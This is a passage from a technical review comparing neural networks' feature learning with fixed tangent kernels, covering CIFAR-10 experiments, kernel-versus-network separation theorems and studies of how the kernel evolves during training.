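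They found the boundary between lazy training and feature learning at α of order 1/√h, and gave a heuristic argument for it. Under the usual scaling, the signal entering each hidden neuron initially changes at a speed of order 1/(α√h), while the time lazy training takes depends on neither α nor h. If α√h is large, training therefore ends before the neurons change much. If it is small, the neurons change substantially while the loss is still high, and the rest of training uses the new features. For a two-layer network, α = 1/√h turns the usual factor of 1/√h into the mean-field factor of 1/h, so the result agrees with Chizat and colleagues' estimate, which it extends to deeper networks.

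The experiments supported this. When Geiger and colleagues rescaled the test-error curves for different widths and plotted them against α√h, the curves coincided. At large α√h, the networks had the same test error as networks whose tangent kernel stayed frozen at its initial value. By this measure, the finite convolutional networks that Arora and colleagues compared with their exact kernel were not clearly lazy, because they had 1,024 channels and an output multiplier of 0.05, which makes α√h only about 1.6.

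In the main experiments, training stopped only once the network had classified every training image correctly by a fixed margin. That removes the chief weakness of the 2019 test on CIFAR-10, its unfinished training. The results depended on the architecture:

| Network | Data | Better regime |
|---|---|---|
| Fully-connected | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, EMNIST letters, CIFAR-10 | lazy |
| Fully-connected | MNIST reduced to 10 numbers per image | feature learning, slightly |
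| Convolutional | CIFAR-10 | feature learning |
| Convolutional | Fashion-MNIST | unclear, best at intermediate α |

Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes, and EMNIST contains handwritten letters. On CIFAR-10, fully-connected networks did better with lazy training under both gradient flow and Adam, a popular variant of stochastic gradient descent. So Chizat and colleagues' finding for VGG-11 does not hold for every network, even on the same images.

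The tasks were somewhat artificial, though. Geiger and colleagues used 10,000 training images and merged the classes at random into two groups, so a network might have to separate cats and lorries from dogs and ships. They cite their later work, in which a convolutional network on MNIST did better with feature learning at every training-set size they tried.

Geiger and colleagues also used the repeated runs to explain part of why wider networks do better. In both regimes, the variance that the random initial weights add to the predictions fell like 1/h. When they averaged the predictions of 20 networks, the test error hardly depended on width as long as α√h stayed the same. If α stays fixed instead, widening a network gradually makes it lazy, which can make the averaged predictions worse if the task favours feature learning.

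They also found that, for networks that did learn features, kernel learning with the network's tangent kernel from the end of training gave essentially the same test error as the network itself. This suggests that any benefit of feature learning ends up in the kernel.

### Baseline networks and full training recipes

Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues at Google (2020) ran the broadest comparison, in *Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks*. They started with plain finite networks, trained on CIFAR-10 with a small learning rate and no regularization, and then added common training practices one at a time. The table gives the better result from two ways of parameterizing the weights. The full recipe is data augmentation, weight decay, large learning rates and early stopping.

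| Architecture | Finite, baseline (%) | Tangent kernel (%) | Finite, full recipe (%) | Best kernel with augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully-connected | 47.82 | 58.28 | 69.35 | 62.40 |
| Convolutional, flattened | 60.73 | 66.78 | 85.63 | 73.23 |
| Convolutional, pooled | 80.61 | 77.00 | 86.68 | 84.82 |

The infinite-width kernel was 10 points more accurate than the baseline network for the fully-connected architecture and 6 points more accurate for the flattened one, but almost 4 points less accurate for the pooled one. Averaging the predictions of 64 fully-connected networks closed the gap, so their lower accuracy was mainly due to variance. Large learning rates, weight decay and early stopping did not make an individual fully-connected network more accurate than the kernel.

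When data augmentation was also used, finite networks were more accurate than the kernels for all three architectures. The comparison isn't quite even, because Lee and colleagues could only approximate augmentation for the kernels, by fitting separate kernels to differently altered copies of the training set and averaging their predictions. But the gap of more than 12 points for the flattened networks is hard to attribute to this approximation alone.

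Two of these practices make a network behave differently from its kernel version even at large width. The first is a large learning rate. Lee, Xiao and colleagues' 2019 theorem holds only for learning rates below a threshold, above which a linearized model diverges. A real network can still train at somewhat higher rates by moving to a region where the loss curves less sharply, and its kernel changes as it moves. The second is weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero. The corresponding penalty in kernel regression pulls them towards their random starting values, so the two lead to different solutions.

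Large learning rates raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points for pooled networks and by about 5 points for flattened networks under the standard parameterization. Weight decay alone usually added 1 or 2 points, but combining it with early stopping added a further 10 to 15 points for flattened networks.

Flattened networks probably have so much to gain because their kernel does not reflect filter sharing. A convolutional layer uses the same filter at every position, so if an object moves, the pattern of activity moves with it. In the infinite-width limit, however, a flattened network with shared filters has the same kernel as one with a separate filter for each position. Lee and colleagues conjectured that a network can benefit from shared filters only far from the kernel regime. In their tests, a wide flattened network was no more robust to shifted images than a fully-connected one, while a narrower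 flattened network with weight decay was much more robust.

They also compared the tangent kernel with the Gaussian-process kernel, which describes networks in which only the last layer trains. The Gaussian-process kernel usually did slightly better, so lazy training of the earlier layers contributed little or nothing to accuracy in these tests. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that the tangent kernel explains the benefits of training every layer of a deep network.

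### The linearized networks of 2019 again

Lee and colleagues also trained linearized networks with gradient descent and ran into the same problem as Chizat and colleagues. Their linearized pooled network never reached 90 per cent training accuracy, even after more than 10 million steps with various learning rates and amounts of weight decay. With batches of 40 images, 10 million steps is nearly 9,000 passes through the training set, compared with 70 in Chizat and colleagues' experiment on α. The network's test accuracy was about 70 per cent.

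They attributed this to conditioning, which is worse for a pooled network than for a flattened or fully-connected one by a factor of the number of pixels, or 1,024 for CIFAR-10. Roughly speaking, a flattened network's kernel compares each position in one image only with the same position in the other. A pooled network's kernel averages over all pairs of positions, and only one pair in 1,024 matches a position with itself. These matching pairs contribute much of what distinguishes an image from every other image, and averaging dilutes their contribution. The kernel's value for two different images is then nearly the same as for an image and itself, which gives the kernel one very large eigenvalue and many tiny ones.

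Numerical precision is a further problem, because beyond about 10,000 examples the smallest eigenvalues of a pooled kernel are lost in the rounding errors of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Lee and colleagues used 64-bit arithmetic for their exact kernels.

Their figures give a rough breakdown of the lost accuracy for one architecture. The ordinary pooled network reached about 80 per cent, its infinite-width kernel 77, and the linearized network 70. Replacing the network with its exact kernel therefore lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points, and the linearized network that gradient descent produced was about 7 points lower still. Those 7 points reflect both unfinished training and the effects of finite width, which Arora and colleagues had found could be severe for pooled networks.

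The 28 and 34 points that VGG-11 and ResNet-18 lost in 2019 are therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features. Much of the loss very likely came from slow optimization and finite-width kernels. The exact share is unknown because VGG-11 and ResNet-18 differ from the simpler networks whose kernels Arora, Lee and their colleagues calculated. Chizat and colleagues' narrower conclusion that the standard VGG-11 was not lazy still holds.

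### Why learned features can help or hurt

Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, used a small example to show what a network loses as it becomes infinitely wide. The example is a two-layer linear network with inputs X, first-layer weights W and H hidden neurons. Once W is known, fitting the second layer is a kernel method with the kernel

X W Wᵀ Xᵀ / H

If H is small, W Wᵀ/H varies a lot between choices of W, and fitting the data can lead to a W that emphasizes the useful input coordinates. As H grows, W Wᵀ/H approaches a multiple of the identity matrix, which weights all coordinates equally. When Aitchison made the labels depend on only one of four coordinates, accuracy on new data peaked at a limited number of hidden neurons and declined as more were added.

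His networks were Bayesian, meaning they average over all weights according to how well these explain the data, so the example isn't about gradient descent. But he also examined a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 in the usual way. Its last hidden layer gave images of the same class very similar representations and images of different classes dissimilar ones, in sharp contrast to the corresponding infinite network. A kernel may come within a few percentage points of such a network's accuracy while representing the images quite differently.

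This makes it puzzling that fully-connected networks often classify images better when lazy. Petrini, Vanden-Eijnden and colleagues (2022) proposed an explanation in *Learning sparse features can lead to overfitting in neural networks*. Feature learning tends to produce a sparse solution, which relies on at most about one neuron per training example. Each ReLU neuron adds a kink to the prediction. Lazy training spreads the change over all the neurons, and their many small contributions add up to a smoother function. Sparse features suit labels that depend on only a few directions, such as those of the three-neuron teacher, but they can hurt accuracy if the correct function varies smoothly in every direction.

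Petrini and colleagues worked this out for two-layer ReLU networks learning a random function on the unit sphere in d dimensions. A number ν measures how smooth the function is. The test error falls like n^(−β) as the number of examples n grows, with

β = min(2(d − 1) + 2, 2ν)/(d − 1) for the tangent kernel

β = min((d − 1) + 3, 2ν)/(d − 1) for feature learning

With d = 11 and a very smooth function, the exponent β is 2.2 for the kernel and 1.3 for feature learning, so ten times as much data divides the error by about 160 for the kernel and about 20 for feature learning. For rough functions, the two exponents are equal. These results come from a scaling argument that was checked numerically but not fully proved.

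These formulas alone can't explain the results on images. The kernel has the better exponent only if ν exceeds (d + 2)/2, and because a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, the function would have to be implausibly smooth. For images, Petrini and colleagues rely on a more specific kind of smoothness, in which slightly stretching or bending a picture rarely changes what it shows. They found that the predictions of fully-connected networks varied less under such deformations after lazy training than after feature learning. Earlier work had linked such stability to accuracy across many architectures. The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it on real images is correlational.

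### Kernel regression on millions of examples

By 2023, a kernel method had slightly outperformed the standard networks in Chizat and colleagues' comparison. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (*Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, 2023) spread the calculation over many machines and solved the equations with a preconditioned iterative method. They expanded the CIFAR-10 training set 20-fold with altered copies and reached a test accuracy of 91.2 per cent, the best result for a pure kernel method at the time. The better of the 2019 networks, the widened ResNet-18, had reached 91.0 per cent, although other networks of its type were already more accurate.

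These accurate kernels require a lot of computation. For CIFAR-10 without the extra copies, the kernel of a strong convolutional architecture takes about 300 GPU hours to compute, compared with less than a minute for a standard Gaussian kernel. Its error is around 10 per cent, compared with around 40 per cent for the Gaussian kernel. The largest kernel that Adlam and colleagues computed, for five million synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10, took up about 100 terabytes. When they tried approximations that needed less computation on 1.6 million of these images, they lost a good deal of accuracy.

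They also reached 44.7 per cent accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, whose images have four times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10. ImageNet has 1.2 million images, fewer than their largest training set, but its thousand classes and higher resolution would require much more computation.

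## 2019 to 2026: proofs that trained networks beat fixed kernels

Experiments on CIFAR-10 can't show whether a fixed kernel would always catch up with a trained network if it had more data or better tuning. From 2019 onwards, theorists answered this question for particular targets (the functions that generate the labels) by proving that a kernel needs far more examples or features to learn them than a network whose features can change.

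### A single neuron

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, chose about the simplest target a network could have, a single ReLU neuron

max(w\*·x + b\*, 0)

whose inputs x follow a standard normal distribution in d dimensions. Gradient descent on one trainable neuron can learn such a target, although the existing proofs usually leave out the bias b\*. Yehudai and Shamir asked how well a weighted sum of r random features can do if training adjusts only the weights u₁, …, uᵣ. The features can be almost any functions, including the tangent features of a network at initialization, as long as their choice doesn't depend on w\*.

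They first consider a linear target w\*·x, where w\* has length 1 and the features are random linear functions. A weighted sum of r such features is a linear function whose weight vector lies in the r-dimensional space spanned by the features' weight vectors. If r is at most d/2, a substantial part of w\* almost certainly lies outside that space, and the squared error is at least ¼, compared with 1 for always predicting zero.

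For the ReLU neuron the cost becomes exponential. The proof adds up 6d² + 1 neurons that share the same w\* but have different biases and mostly alternating signs, which produces a zigzag wave along the direction w\*. In high dimensions, a fast wave along a random direction has almost no correlation with any function fixed in advance. Each random feature is therefore nearly useless for predicting the wave. But the wave is only a sum of neurons, so if the random features could cheaply approximate every one of those neurons, they could approximate the wave too. At least one neuron must be out of reach. For a squared error of 1/50 or less, the theorem requires

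r · max|uᵢ| ≥ e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the largest weight must be exponential in d. This leaves open the possibility of a moderate number of features with gigantic weights, though Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the restriction on the weights is unnecessary.

The theorem also requires extremely high accuracy. Its w\* has length d³, which is a million for d = 100. If the neuron is rescaled so that its weight vector has length 1, the permitted squared error is 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, which is far more precise than any classifier needs to be. At looser accuracy, a polynomial of moderate degree can approximate the neuron, and Yehudai and Shamir prove in the same paper that random features can learn low-degree polynomials.

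### What d^ℓ examples can teach a kernel

Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension*, worked out how many examples kernel regression needs to reach ordinary accuracy. Their inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, where any reasonable target function splits into uncorrelated constant, linear, quadratic, cubic and higher-degree parts. If the number of examples n lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), with a small margin at both ends, then for large d kernel regression learns the parts up to degree ℓ and essentially nothing of the rest.

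This holds for every rotation-invariant kernel, meaning one whose value doesn't change when both inputs are rotated in the same way. The infinite-width tangent kernel of a fully-connected network is rotation-invariant at any depth under the usual Gaussian initialization, so adding layers doesn't help.

The limit comes from the kernel's even-handedness. Because it treats all directions alike, it must have the same eigenvalue for all the independent polynomials of a given degree. For degree k this eigenvalue is of order 1/d^k, and there are roughly d^k/k! polynomials, so each degree gets a more or less fixed share of the kernel's capacity, spread thinly over all of them. A target that uses only one cubic polynomial is no easier for the kernel than one that mixes them all. Ghorbani and colleagues' formula for the number of polynomials gives the following for d = 100:

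| Degree | Independent polynomials | Examples a kernel needs (order of magnitude) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10² |
| 2 | 5,049 | 10⁴ |
| 3 | 171,600 | 10⁶ |
| 4 | 4,416,225 | 10⁸ |

The target x₁³ − 3x₁ depends on only one of d = 100 input coordinates, but a kernel needs about a million examples to do better than predicting zero. If the target is instead one neuron with a suitable activation, gradient descent on a single neuron learns it from about d log d examples, or 460 if we ignore the constant.

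These thresholds also explain the 2019 teacher-student experiment. It used 1,000 examples with input dimension d = 100. Since 1,000 is between d and d², a lazy student should learn little beyond the linear part of its three-neuron teacher.

Tuning can't bring a kernel method's error below the lower bound. The bound holds even for the best possible coefficients on the n kernel functions, chosen with full knowledge of the target, so it covers every loss function, penalty and stopping time. It doesn't depend on slow optimization, which made the CIFAR-10 results of 2019 harder to interpret. Kernel regression with little or no penalty already reaches the bound. A wide lazy network faces the same limit because its test error is nearly the same as its kernel's, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*.

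Finite width is a second limit, even with unlimited data. With between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1) neurons, a network with only its output weights trained can fit polynomials up to degree ℓ. Linearizing the network in its first-layer weights instead raises the maximum degree to ℓ+1, since each neuron then has d adjustable parameters. In simulations with d = 30 and d = 50, Ghorbani and colleagues found that this tangent model learned a quadratic target as the data grew but never beat a constant prediction on a cubic one. When they used their knowledge of the cubic target to place the first-layer weights along the coordinate axes, the error fell well below that baseline.

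### Targets that defeat every kernel

Convolutional kernels, which are the most accurate kernels on CIFAR-10, depend on which pixels are neighbours, so they are not rotation-invariant and the d^ℓ thresholds don't apply to them. Ruling out every kernel takes a different kind of proof.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2019), in *What Can ResNet Learn Efficiently, Going Beyond Kernels?*, proved that residual networks efficiently learn a class of functions that includes three-layer residual networks with smooth activations, whatever the distribution of the inputs. For some simple functions in this class, the network's test error is much smaller than that of any kernel method given the same number of examples. They also proved that the network has a computational advantage over linear regression on any set of features.

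*Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* (Malach and colleagues, 2021) constructs a two-parameter model that reaches any chosen small error after a single gradient step, while its tangent kernel at initialization does no better than always predicting zero. For a related family of problems, kernels with polynomially many features can improve on that prediction by at most an exponentially small amount, even if the kernel is random. But a two-parameter model that succeeds in one step must have much of the answer built into its design. Such examples prove that the gap between gradient descent and kernels can be as wide as possible, but they give little evidence of how wide it is for targets that weren't designed to produce it.

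### One large gradient step

Two papers from 2022 use ordinary two-layer networks and a less contrived kind of target. The simplest is a single-index target, which depends on the input only through u·x for some unknown direction u. A network can learn u during training, and the first gradient may already point toward it, while a fixed kernel has to allow for every possible u.

In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) let the number of examples, the input dimension and the width N grow in proportion. In this regime, a rotation-invariant kernel can learn only linear functions. They took one gradient step on the first layer, then fitted the output weights to fresh data by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. They found that the first gradient is nearly rank one, so it moves all the neurons' weights along nearly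 the same line. The direction of that line is the average of the inputs weighted by their labels, which estimates the linear part of the target.

The benefit depends on the size of the gradient step. If the learning rate stays constant as N grows, the new features always improve on the random ones, but the fitted model still can't beat the best linear function of the input. Each weight moves far less than its initial size, and the network remains close to the kernel regime. If the learning rate is √N times larger, the weights change by an amount comparable to their initial size. For some targets, the fitted model then outperforms all the random-feature and rotation-invariant kernels that Ba and colleagues considered.

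Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent*, followed the process through to a full guarantee. One of their examples shows how it works. With z = u·x, the target is

f(x) = ½(z² − 1) + (z⁴ − 6z² + 3)/(4√3)

The inputs are again standard normal and u has length 1. The quadratic and quartic parts are uncorrelated, and each accounts for half of the target's mean square. For d = 100, a kernel needs about 10⁴ examples to learn the quadratic part and 10⁸ to learn the quartic part.

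The doubling trick of Chizat and Bach makes the network's initial output exactly zero, so its initial errors are the labels with their signs reversed. Damian and colleagues also subtract the best constant and linear fit from the labels beforehand.

Training then takes one gradient step on the first layer. For neuron j, with incoming weights wⱼ and output weight aⱼ, the gradient is the average of −2aⱼf(x)x, counting only the inputs for which the neuron is on. With normally distributed inputs, the largest term in this average is

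−(2aⱼ/√(2π)) H wⱼ

where H is the target's matrix of second derivatives, averaged over all inputs. The quadratic part of the target contributes uuᵀ to H, and the quartic part averages out to zero. Since H = uuᵀ, the gradient is approximately

−(2aⱼ/√(2π)) (u·wⱼ) u

The gradient therefore lies along u for every neuron, whatever its initial weights. The factor u·wⱼ is typically only about 0.1 for d = 100, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to u, so the step uses a large learning rate to compensate. The same step includes just enough weight decay to cancel the old weights, which leaves only the gradient, so every neuron computes a function of u·x alone.

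The procedure then draws new random biases, which spread the neurons' kinks along the line u. After that, training changes only the output weights, with weight decay, which amounts to ridge regression on fixed features. This stage is a kernel method again, but it now fits a curve in one variable instead of a function of a hundred variables. Geiger and colleagues had seen something similar in their experiments, where the benefit of feature learning ended up in the network's final kernel.

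Finding u accounts for most of the examples. The useful part of the gradient has a size of about 1/√d, while averaging over n examples leaves a random error of about √(d/n). The error is the smaller of the two once n exceeds roughly d². For a polynomial of degree p that depends on r directions, Damian and colleagues prove that about

d²r + dr^p

examples are enough, compared with d^p for a kernel. With d = 100, three relevant directions and degree 4, that is about 38,000 examples instead of 100 million (ignoring constants, logarithms and a factor that depends on how evenly H covers the relevant directions).

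They tested the example target with d = 10 and networks of 100 and 1,000 neurons. Both the random-features model and the linearized network levelled off at an error of ½, having learned the quadratic half of the target and none of the quartic half. The one-step method brought its excess error close to zero, even with 100 neurons.

### When the first gradient reveals nothing

Both 2022 results require the first gradient to contain information about the target. With normally distributed inputs, the cubic x₁³ − 3x₁ doesn't meet this requirement. It has no linear part, which Ba and colleagues' step relies on, and its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero, so H is also zero. So neither positive theorem covers this standard example of a kernel's weakness.

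Such targets are hard for gradient methods too. Damian and colleagues prove a lower bound for polynomials of degree p in a single unknown direction, which suggests that gradient descent needs at least about d^(p/2) examples to learn them. For a cubic with d = 100, that is 1,000 examples, compared with a million for the kernel. The argument is partly heuristic because the theorem assumes an adversary can choose the errors in the gradient, whereas sampling errors are random. The bound is consistent with a large advantage over kernels on such cubics but does not prove one.

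A network that has learned the direction u from another task can learn the cubic from few examples. Damian and colleagues first trained a network on a target with a quadratic part along u, then refitted only the output weights to the pure cubic. After training on at least d² examples of the first task, the network needed only a handful of examples of the second to reach better than trivial accuracy. After only d examples of the first task, it again needed about d³ examples of the second.

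Longer training can also find directions that the first step misses. *The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1, and targets that depend on only a few of them. A target has the merged-staircase property if its terms can be ordered so that each adds at most one new coordinate. The function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has it, but x₁x₂x₃ alone does not. In the first function, the term x₁ makes the neurons' weights on the first coordinate grow. Once they have grown, the term x₁x₂ produces a gradient on the second coordinate's weights, and then x₁x₂x₃ does the same for the third. A fixed kernel that treats all coordinates alike has to allow for every product of three coordinates, and with 100 coordinates there are 161,700 such products.

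Abbe and colleagues proved that the property is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for stochastic gradient descent under mean-field scaling to learn such a target from a number of examples proportional to d. Which targets can be learned with that many examples also depends on how training starts. The "exclusive or" function x₁x₂ lacks the property, yet Damian and colleagues point out that two-layer networks can learn a noisy version of it from a number of examples proportional to d. They attribute the difference to the staircase analysis starting with all the hidden weights at zero.

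### How far these proofs are from ordinary training

Some of these proofs rely on a training procedure that nobody uses for image classifiers. It takes one giant step on the first layer, draws new biases, and then trains only the output layer. Damian and colleagues left joint training of the two layers as an open problem, because the layers then depend on each other in ways that are hard to control. Ba and colleagues needed fresh data to train the output layer for a similar reason. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019) analyzes training of the whole first layer, but in a network whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU and whose output weights stay fixed at 1. Every training step also uses a new example.

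The lower bounds for kernels are unaffected by this, since they hold however the kernel method is trained. But the positive theorems establish only that some gradient-based procedure beats the kernel, so experiments are needed to show that the usual one does. The 2019 student networks, whose two layers were trained together, are evidence that it can.

The assumption about the inputs affects both halves. Unlike real data, Gaussian and spherical data have no preferred direction. Simon and colleagues remark that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization", so theorists have little to replace the Gaussian with.

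### When the data are themselves low-dimensional

Fashion-MNIST shows how much the distribution of the data affects what kernels can learn. In *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) found that kernels were about as accurate as a trained two-layer network on this dataset, and only the linear fit fell behind. If the 784-pixel images were spread evenly in all directions, a rotation-invariant kernel would need on the order of 784², or about 615,000, images to learn anything beyond a linear function, and the training set has only 60,000.

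Their explanation is that images vary mostly in their low frequencies, the broad patterns of light and dark, and that the labels depend mostly on these too. They modelled this with inputs that have d₀ signal coordinates, each with variance s², and d − d₀ noise coordinates with variance 1. The target depends only on the signal. The earlier thresholds for kernels still hold, but an effective dimension takes the place of d:

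d_eff = max(d₀, d/s²)

Their simulations use d = 1,024 and d₀ = 16. At these values, if signal and noise have equal variance, the effective dimension is 1,024 and a kernel needs about a million examples to learn a quadratic. If the variance of the signal is 64 times that of the noise, the effective dimension drops to 16 and about 256 examples are enough. The kernel then does as well as one that uses only the coordinates that matter.

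The theory is less complete for trained networks. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that the best network of a given width can approximate the target equally well at any signal strength, but they don't prove that training finds this network. In their simulations, the trained networks also got worse as the signal weakened, though more slowly than the kernels. The researchers had no explanation for this.

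They tested the idea on real images by damaging the structure they thought kernels relied on. When they added noise to the high frequencies of Fashion-MNIST images, in both the training and test sets, the data became more evenly spread and the kernels' accuracy fell quickly. The network also lost accuracy but ended up well ahead. They also replaced the low frequencies of CIFAR-10 images with random noise of the same mean and covariance, which forced the classifiers to rely on fine detail. A small convolutional network again lost much less accuracy than its tangent kernel.

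This largely reconciles the theorems with the kernels' good results on CIFAR-10. Learning the relevant directions helps a lot when they are hidden among many equally prominent ones, as they were for the three-neuron teacher, and much less when they already stand out in the data. The match is only qualitative, since no one has measured an effective dimension for CIFAR-10 that would predict the size of the gap between networks and kernels.

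### Sharp thresholds for wide teachers

Most of the separation results above keep the number of relevant directions small while the input dimension grows. Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, let the two grow in proportion. Their teacher has k neurons with output weights v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ …, which in the main case shrink like 1/i^β for neuron i. They calculated the lowest error ε that any method could reach from n noisy examples, and found that neuron i becomes learnable once

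(n/d) · vᵢ² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends only on the activation function. Here Δ is the variance of the noise in the labels.

As the amount of data grows, the teacher's neurons become learnable one at a time, in order of importance. When a neuron becomes learnable, the accuracy with which its direction can be recovered jumps suddenly. For β above ½, the error is of order k_c·d/n, where k_c is the number of learnable neurons. With β = 1, four times as much data doubles the number of learnable neurons and halves the error. Once all k neurons are learnable, the error falls like 1/n. With two hidden layers, nothing is learnable until n reaches the order of the first layer's width times d.

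These limits apply to every learner and involve no kernel, but they can be compared with the d^ℓ thresholds for rotation-invariant kernels. With n = d^1.5 examples, such a kernel learns only the linear part of the target. With the same number of examples and β = 1, about d^0.25 of the teacher's neurons are learnable, which is ten neurons if d is 10,000.

Nguyen and Barbier derived their formulas with a heuristic method from statistical physics and checked them by simulation. The simulations started with the learnable neurons already set to the teacher's values, so they test the calculated optimum but don't show that an algorithm can find it from scratch. Runs with Adam provide some evidence on that question. For a teacher with 100 neurons and 200 input dimensions, students with about k_c neurons followed the predicted rates with a small gap. Wider students did worse because their spare neurons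 fit noise in directions that couldn't be learned from so little data.

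## 2020 to 2026: how the tangent kernel changes during training

The separation theorems concern artificial targets, and the α experiment with VGG-11 established only that one standard classifier was not lazy. Neither shows when an ordinary network leaves the lazy regime. The timing matters because if the tangent kernel changed briefly and then stayed fixed, the rest of training would be kernel regression with a better kernel, and much of the existing theory would apply to it.

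### Measuring a changing kernel

To see how much a kernel has changed, one can treat the kernel matrices **K** and **K**' at two moments of training as long lists of numbers and compare their directions:

kernel distance = 1 − ⟨**K**, **K**'⟩ / (‖**K**‖ ‖**K**'‖)

Here ⟨**K**, **K**'⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖**K**‖² is ⟨**K**, **K**⟩. The distance is zero if one matrix is a multiple of the other. This makes sense because doubling a kernel speeds up training but doesn't change the final kernel-regression prediction.

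Kernel-label alignment measures how well the kernel suits the task. For two classes with labels +1 and −1, it is

y·**K**y / (‖**K**‖ ‖y‖²)

The alignment reaches its maximum of 1 when the kernel treats all images of one class as identical and images of different classes as exact opposites. If each of 1,000 images resembled only itself, the alignment would be 1/√1000, or about 0.03.

A more practical test is to train the full network for t epochs, replace it with its first-order expansion around the weights it has reached, and then train only that linear model. Setting t = 0 gives the ordinary linearized model. If a larger t gives a lower test error, the network has learned something useful that its initial kernel lacked.

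A kernel can change a lot during training without improving. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) trained VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 with progressively smaller scale factors, then used the learned features to classify CIFAR-100, which has a hundred different classes. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose as training became less lazy, but dropped sharply at the smallest scales. They also found cases where alignment scores did not correctly rank networks by how much task-relevant information their initial features held.

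### The first few epochs

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, tracked the tangent kernel of ResNet-20, a small residual network, over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The kernel changed very fast at first and slowly after a few epochs, but it never stopped changing. The slowdown also appeared with a constant learning rate, so scheduled cuts in the learning rate did not cause it.

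The kernel's early change was useful. A model linearized after three or four epochs had at most a third of the error of one linearized at the start. A model linearized somewhere between epochs 30 and 90 essentially matched the network trained for all 200 epochs. Other residual networks and a simple convolutional network gave similar results.

They also copied the network at various points in training and trained the copies on different random batches. Copies made in the first two or three epochs usually ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of higher error on the straight line between them. Copies made later ended in the same region, and the barrier disappeared at about the time the kernel began to change more slowly.

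Kernel theory assumes large width and tiny steps, and either assumption might have failed here. To test the effect of step size, Fort and colleagues continued training the full network from epoch t with the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. When t was within the first few epochs, this network did clearly better than the linear model, so large steps alone do not explain the linear model's poor results. For later t, the two did about equally well.

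The accuracy of a model linearized at epoch t doesn't measure the kernel alone, because the model starts from the network's predictions at that epoch. Fort and colleagues also stopped the linear training where the test error was lowest, which raises the reported accuracy. Both points weaken the apparent support for a partial kernel account, in which a short non-linear phase is followed by something close to kernel regression.

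### Alignment before the loss falls

If the initial weights are very small, the kernel can finish changing shape before the training loss noticeably falls. In *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) call this silent alignment. They derived it for a two-layer linear network a·Wx that learns labels sβ·x, where β has length 1 and s sets the size of the labels. The inputs are whitened, meaning they have been linearly transformed to vary equally in all directions.

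While the weights are tiny, the output is close to zero and the errors are almost equal to the labels. The weights then follow

da/dt = sWβ and dW/dt = saβᵀ

Both layers grow exponentially at the rate s, and the first layer grows only along β. After a time of order 1/s, the tangent kernel is roughly a multiple of

x·x' + (β·x)(β·x')

The second term makes two inputs more similar if they agree along the direction that determines the label. The output takes longer to reach the size of the labels than the kernel takes to align with this direction, because the output is a product of two small quantities. If the initial weights have scale σ, the output takes a time of about (1/s)·log(s/σ²). With s = 1 and σ = 0.01, that is about 9, compared with about 1 for the alignment. After the alignment, the kernel grows without changing shape, so the network ends close to the kernel-regression solution for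 its final kernel.

Atanasov and colleagues estimate that κ, the relative change in a network's derivative divided by the relative change in its loss, is of order σ^(−L) for a network with L layers. When σ is small, κ is very large, which is the opposite of lazy training.

In a two-layer ReLU network trained on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of zeros and ones, the kernel's alignment settled at around time 50, before the loss began to fall at around time 300. Regression with the final kernel matched the network's predictions on test images well, but regression with the initial kernel did not.

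Whitening matters because ordinary images vary far more in some directions than in others. Without it, the first-layer weights initially turn towards Σβ, where Σ is the input covariance matrix. They then have to turn towards β while the loss is falling, so the kernel changes shape at the same time as the predictions. On unwhitened CIFAR-10 images, the final kernel approximated a ReLU network less closely than on whitened ones, though still much better than the initial kernel did.

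Nakamuta and Teramae (2026), in *Learning Reshapes Power-Law Anisotropy in Internal Representations*, exactly solved a wide two-layer linear network with uneven inputs. They followed the kernel formed by the hidden layer's activity, which is one part of the tangent kernel. If the input variances fall like k^(−p) with rank k, and the squared strengths of the target's components fall like k^(−q), then the kernel's eigenvalues keep falling like k^(−p) in the lazy regime. With feature learning, the exponent can rise towards 3p + q and then drop to p + q or p + q/2. For example, when p and q are both 1, it rises from 1 towards 4 and then drops to 2 or 1.5. The exponent partway through training can therefore be further from its final value than it was at the start.

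### How fast the error falls with more data

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared networks and kernels over a range of training-set sizes. The test error of many networks falls roughly like n^(−b), where n is the number of training examples, and they estimated the exponent b.

The main task was to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m, a large collection of synthetic images resembling those in CIFAR-10, and the other was to decide whether a digit in a photographed house number was odd or even. The networks were small convolutional networks with 64 channels in the first layer and the usual tangent-kernel scaling. The networks and the kernels trained with the same optimizer and settings, so all of them would have matched at infinite width.

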